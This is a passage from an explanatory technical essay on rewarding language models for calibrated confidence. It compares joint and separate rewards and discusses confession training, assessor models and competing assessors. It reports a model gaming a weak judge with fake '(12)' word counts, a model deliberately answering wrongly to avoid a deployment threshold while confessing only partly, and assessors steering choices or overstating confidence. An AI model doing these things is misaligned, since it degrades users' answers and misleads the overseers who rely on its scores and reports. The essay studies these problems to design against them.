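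The Brier penalty in a joint reward doesn't create this conflict either. In the example, a right output loses 0.0025 and a wrong one 0.72, so the penalty also favours right answers. When the model states low confidence, the penalty favours wrong answers instead. At 15%, a right answer loses 0.72 and a wrong one 0.02, but if the penalty has weight 1, the point for correctness is larger than the difference.

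Joint training still lowered accuracy in their experiments. Their method, DCPO, puts the answer before the confidence and trains each on its own reward. They compared it with training on correctness alone and with training on the usual correctness plus Brier reward. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests or three code tests.

| Model and tests | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, joint | Accuracy, separate | Calibration error, joint | Calibration error, separate |
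|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 49.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 54.1% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 8.3% | 14.1% | 10.6% | 14.1% | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 44.2% | 51.4% | 48.2% | 51.5% | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Training with separate rewards kept all the accuracy of correctness-only training and calibrated the model about as well as the joint reward did. The correctness-only model in the first row didn't have to state a confidence. When it had to, its accuracy fell to 57.4%, less than a percentage point above that of the model trained with the joint reward.

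In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the same joint reward lowered accuracy by less than a point on the training subjects, so the loss isn't inherent to joint training. In every row above, the joint copy falls between the untrained model and the correctness-only one, as it did in Lee and Lee's experiments. Slower learning would produce this pattern, and these runs lasted only about 120 steps in mathematics and 90 in code. The results are also consistent with the weak incentive on hard questions. Qwen3-8B lost no accuracy on MATH-500, where it gets about 90% right, but on a 2024 competition it got 33% under the joint reward and 42% under DCPO. That competition has only 30 questions, so the gap is fewer than three questions.

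DCPO's confidence reward isn't proper. It is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target halfway between the output's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the group's share of right answers. Suppose 70% of a large group is right and the model can't tell which answers those are. The target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one, so the best confidence to report is 0.85, the more likely target. At a 30% success rate, the best report is 0.15. Squaring the difference would make the best reports match the true success rates, 0.7 and 0.3. Because DCPO rewards the answer and the confidence separately, this flaw distorts only the confidence.

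Ma and colleagues mix the two targets because a single result is noisy, and the group's share can't show the model which of its answers is right, since it is the same for every answer to a question. Calibration error was 0.209 with the group's share alone, 0.138 with single results and 0.128 with the mixture.

When they trained the confidence off-policy, on old outputs that the current model hadn't written, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3% and calibration error rose to 0.22.

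### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) applies the same separation to written reports. After answering, the model is asked to write a report, called a confession, that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession. This score is used to train only the confession and never changes the reward for the main answer.

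Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare rewarding the answer and the confession separately to a tip line where wrongdoers can collect a reward for turning themselves in and still keep the proceeds. If an admission lowered the main reward, the model would gain by hiding its faults. If the confession's reward also trained the answer, the model could gain by deliberately committing an obvious fault and admitting it, which is similar to answering "banana" with a confidence of 0.

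OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. Another experiment used a weak judge for both rewards. The task set a length for each sentence, and because the judge counted badly, the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The main answers got worse while the judge's scores for them rose, but the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model confessed to nearly every failure.

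Barak and colleagues say this happens because an honest confession is easy to check. If a lie fools the judge half the time, honesty earns more reward as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time. A judge that can't reliably count a whole letter can still check one sentence that the model points to.

Unlike with a confession, a model can't point to evidence that its chance of being right is 70% rather than 80%. Confession training also uses no graded results, which a proper score needs. The experiment therefore supports keeping the rewards separate, but it doesn't show that a judge could replace the Brier score.

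A model that fails on purpose and states 0% confidence is well calibrated, so its confidence wouldn't reveal that the failure was deliberate. A confession that gives the model's reasons could, but the evidence that confession training helps here is mixed. In one test, a model learned that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. After confession training, fewer of its reports on this test counted as full confessions. In most of the reports that fell short, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't clearly say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

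### A second model as the assessor

A trainer can remove the influence of shared weights by having another model state the confidence. This also works for models whose weights aren't public. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rate how likely answers from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o were to be correct. Over five sets of questions, the Llama model's average calibration error was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own ratings. It was only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, ranking a right answer above a wrong one 63% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-4o.

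In their training method, the assessor assigns a probability to reporting each whole percentage from 0 to 100. The loss is the average Brier penalty over all 101 values, weighted by those probabilities, so training doesn't need to sample confidences. This loss is lowest when all the probability is on the percentage closest to p. Training used 2,000 answers and took four minutes on four graphics processors.

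Assessors often do worse on unfamiliar subjects. Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared their method with a probe, a small network that uses the answering model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is right. On TriviaQA, which both were trained on, the probe had a slightly lower calibration error (0.019) than their method (0.023). On medical exam questions, the probe's error was 0.21 and their method's was 0.11.

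In *Confidence Before Answering*, a probe trained on mathematics had an error of 0.12 on mathematics and 0.71 on code. The 7-billion-parameter model got 77% of the code problems right, so the probe must have rated most of them as very unlikely to be answered correctly. A separate assessor that saw only the question had an error of 0.24 on mathematics and 0.29 on code, while the CoCA model, rating itself, had 0.10 and 0.16. But the probe did best on factual questions.

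Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may report on itself more accurately because it can still use the activations that produced its answer. They haven't yet measured this advantage. Access to activations can't be the whole explanation, because a probe also has that access and still transferred badly to code.

### Assessors that compete

An assessor that rates finished answers can't influence the outcome it forecasts. But if a system uses it to rate several candidate answers and shows the user the highest-rated one, the assessor has the same incentive as the expert adviser described earlier to steer the choice towards a predictable option.

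Hudson's remedy is to have two or more assessors rate every candidate and reward each assessor with its own score minus the average score of the others. The system uses the highest rating for each candidate. Suppose that in the earlier example, under the logarithmic score, one candidate answer is 50% likely to be right and another 25%. A single forecaster would gain by steering the choice to the 25% answer. With two assessors who know both chances, choosing that answer raises both scores equally, so each assessor's reward stays at zero. If one assessor states 20% for the better candidate, the other's honest rating of 50% still gets it chosen. The dishonest assessor then scores −0.92 on average against the other's −0.69, a loss of 0.22.

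Hudson also proves that no other symmetric score gives this protection for every set of preferences a decision-maker might have, so a trainer can't expect a score chosen without this goal in mind to create the right incentive.

The proof assumes that all assessors have the same information. Without that, an assessor can gain by overstating its confidence. Suppose two assessors both know that candidate A is 90% likely to be right. Candidate B is 80% likely to be right, but only the first assessor knows this, and the second thinks it is 50%. If the first assessor is honest, the system picks A and neither gains an advantage. If it states 91% for B, the system picks B. Under the Brier score, the first assessor's average penalty is then 0.17 and the second's is 0.25, so the first gains while the user gets a worse answer.

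Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the training gradient included the forecast's effect on the decision. Without competition, the model became more accurate about the actions it steered towards and less accurate about the rest, and the decisions soon stopped improving. When models competed, accuracy across all actions and decision quality both kept rising. Competition also removed steering that a model had already learned. In some runs the competitors were two slightly different versions of one model, so the method doesn't always require training a second model.

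When answers are simply right or wrong, a trainer can get the same protection from one assessor by rewarding it for correctness and adding a Brier reward for its confidence in the answer it chose. Competition is more useful when the trainer can't put a value on each outcome in advance.

### What separation costs

The masking method needs a clear boundary between the answer and the confidence. The boundary is easy to find when the confidence is a number after a marker, but harder when a model expresses doubt throughout an essay with words such as "probably". A separate assessor doesn't need this boundary, but it is another model to train and run, and it needs retraining when the answering model changes.

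Separate rewards also remove a reason to check an answer. In the earlier example, a check moved p from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1, which added 0.16 to the expected reward under correctness plus Brier and nothing under correctness alone. With separate rewards, the work before the answer is rewarded only for correctness, so a check there adds nothing. The trainer can restore the incentive by letting the model check its work after the answer, in the part trained on the Brier score. The check then lowers the average Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.09, the same gain of 0.16.

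Separate rewards control which tokens training reinforces, whereas the theorem about safe joint rewards covers any agent that maximises its total expected reward. If a model learned to value the sum of its two rewards, and that sum favoured failure, it could still plan to fail even though neither reward had directly taught it to. A trainer can get both protections by choosing separate rewards whose sum would also be a safe joint reward, such as correctness plus a Brier reward with weight 1.
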